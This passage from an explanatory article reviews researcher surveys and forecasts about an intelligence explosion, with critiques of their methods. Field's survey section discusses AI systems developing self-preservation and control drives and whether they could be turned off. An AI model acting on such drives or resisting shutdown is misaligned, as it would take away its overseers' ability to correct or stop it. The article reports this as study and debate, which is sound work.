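Researchers were more cautious about what would happen soon after machines reached human level. AI Impacts defined this level, which it called "high-level machine intelligence", as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In all three surveys, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years later, and a 50 or 60 per cent chance that it would be after thirty years. In 2016, the median chance of a dramatic increase in the pace of global technological progress was 20 per cent after two years and 80 per cent after thirty. The typical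 respondent thought machines would probably become far better than people within decades, and gave a fast takeoff a small but real chance. All these answers are from before AI agents took over much of the coding at the leading companies, so they are poor evidence of what researchers think now.

### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts announced its fourth survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers had answered in December 2024, so their responses were already old when the announcement came out. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes the method. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 e-mail addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 per cent, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

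The survey is relevant to the intelligence explosion mainly because it gives dates for high-level machine intelligence, the starting point for the earlier questions about what would follow. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. But when AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. This is odd, because a machine that did every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and wording may contribute. Because the answers to two nearly identical questions are 56 years apart, neither date deserves much weight.

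By its own account, the survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. That could particularly affect the results on an intelligence explosion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 AI researchers, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company researchers see unpublished results, which may make them better informed, but they also work for firms whose value depends partly on rapid progress.

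### Forecasts of speed

The Forecasting Research Institute asks for predictions that someone can later check. In spring 2026 it questioned a panel of AI experts, a group of "superforecasters" (generalists with a strong record of prediction) and members of the public. Some questions concerned METR's time horizon, this time for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time rather than half the time. The longest such horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June, gives these median forecasts:

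| Group | Longest horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' 2026 figure implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would reach eight hours in autumn 2027, but their median date for that is 2030. Together, the answers imply a slowdown, the opposite of an explosion. The inference is loose, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. METR also added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart on 8 May, towards the end of the survey, so people who had already answered couldn't take it into account.

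A pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) asked about acceleration more directly. Forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. The median estimate was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. So these forecasters thought a threefold speed-up would probably not happen even with very capable machine researchers, and Good's explosion would need a much larger speed-up.

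### A joint statement by 22 researchers

The September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues is a joint statement rather than a survey. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz also signed, in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

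They hold that an explosion has not begun and might never come, because limits such as scarce chips and new ideas getting harder to find could hold progress back. But they think preliminary evidence suggests one is possible, and that governments should prepare before it starts. Among other measures, they propose that companies report how much of their research is automated, that outside auditors work inside some companies, and that governments develop ways to pause particular research projects.

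The list of signatories shows that people inside the companies share a concern that critics often associate with outsiders. It doesn't show how common the concern is, since nobody knows how many researchers would have refused to sign. A news headline can also make the statement sound more definite than it is. Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, ties the warning to AI starting to improve itself, which in the weak sense it already does, but Chan and colleagues wrote that the window may close once an intelligence explosion begins.

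### What researchers think about drives

Severin Field asked about drives in a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field e-mailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10 per cent responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three of the statements concern drives and shutdown:

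| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

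About half of the respondents expected drives to emerge, and the three professions differed little on this. They differed much more on whether a machine would be easy to turn off. Many academics and engineers apparently think a machine could have a drive to preserve itself and still be easy to turn off.

The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. If two or three had chosen the next lower answer for the first statement, their average would have matched the academics'. Their disagreement with the third statement is too large to explain in this way, though it still comes from very few people.

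The wording of the first statement also combines several ideas. Someone who accepts Omohundro's argument about survival might agree with it, or might disagree because "spontaneously" suggests an instinct that appears without any goal to serve. One respondent wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that language models have no motivations of their own, much as Zador and LeCun argue.

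### Familiarity and concern

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. For "instrumental convergence", 21 per cent knew the term well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The abstract gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results. Among academics, 70 per cent were unfamiliar with the term. A third of all respondents were unfamiliar even with the alignment problem, the general question of how to make AI systems pursue human values.

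People who knew these terms tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29 per cent thought that future AIs would be tools without goals or drives, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. The gap was wider for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15 per cent of people who knew that term thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of those who didn't.

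Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research, rather than from disagreeing with it. If so, reading it should change people's minds. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and may choose to work on them, so concern could also lead to reading.

Field's recruitment method alone could produce the pattern. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. In a hypothetical sample of 100 academics, 20 know the term, 80 don't, and 40 per cent of each group are worried about a catastrophe, so familiarity is unrelated to worry. If ten safety researchers who all know the term and are all worried join the sample, 60 per cent of the people who know the term are worried, compared with 40 per cent of those who don't.

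Field ran a small experiment to test whether reading about AI risk makes people more concerned. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned short texts: an extract from Stuart Russell on AI risk, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Participants then rated the statements again. Concern rose slightly, but not enough for Field to conclude that the reading had any effect. Only 87 people completed the second rating, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. The result is a reason to doubt that one short text converts many sceptics, but it can't rule out a modest effect, or a larger one from years of study.

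The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in one account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. LeCun said in the 2019 exchange that he had always understood Russell's argument, yet he remained unpersuaded. Field also found that the most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning. A sceptic could claim from this that concern comes from ignorance of engineering, but would have the same trouble proving it.

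### Who answers and what they are asked

When only one in ten people answers a survey, a small difference in willingness to reply can change the result. If half of all researchers were worried about AI, and 12 per cent of them replied but only 8 per cent of the others did, then 60 per cent of the answers would come from worried people. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection to the 2023 survey, which had a response rate of 15 per cent. In the peer-reviewed version of the results, Grace and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that some kinds of researcher were over-represented, but those who replied could still have different opinions about AI from others of the same age, country and field.

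An extreme case of self-selection comes from a public event on AI risk at Harvard. Before it began, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to who chose to attend, and partly to changes in the question and the two years of AI progress between the survey and the event.

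The result can depend as much on which average is used as on who is surveyed. The researchers' mean answer in 2023 was 16.2 per cent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. In the December 2024 survey, the median rose to 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. The wording of the question affected these answers less than it affected the predicted dates. Portfolio reports a mean of 18.2 per cent when AI Impacts pooled the answers to three versions of the question.

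Summaries can also misstate the question that people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict what share of the panel's members would say, by 2030, that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23 per cent. According to a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of a rapid path, then corrected its wording after criticism. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be slow could still answer 23 per cent if she expects about a quarter of her colleagues to disagree.

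In a newer poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26.2 per cent said that recursive self-improvement already exists, and another 21.4 per cent expected it within two years. Cybernews defined it as a system helping to make a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. These results also need careful reading, because researchers could say that such a system exists or is coming soon without believing that each round of improvement will come faster than the last.
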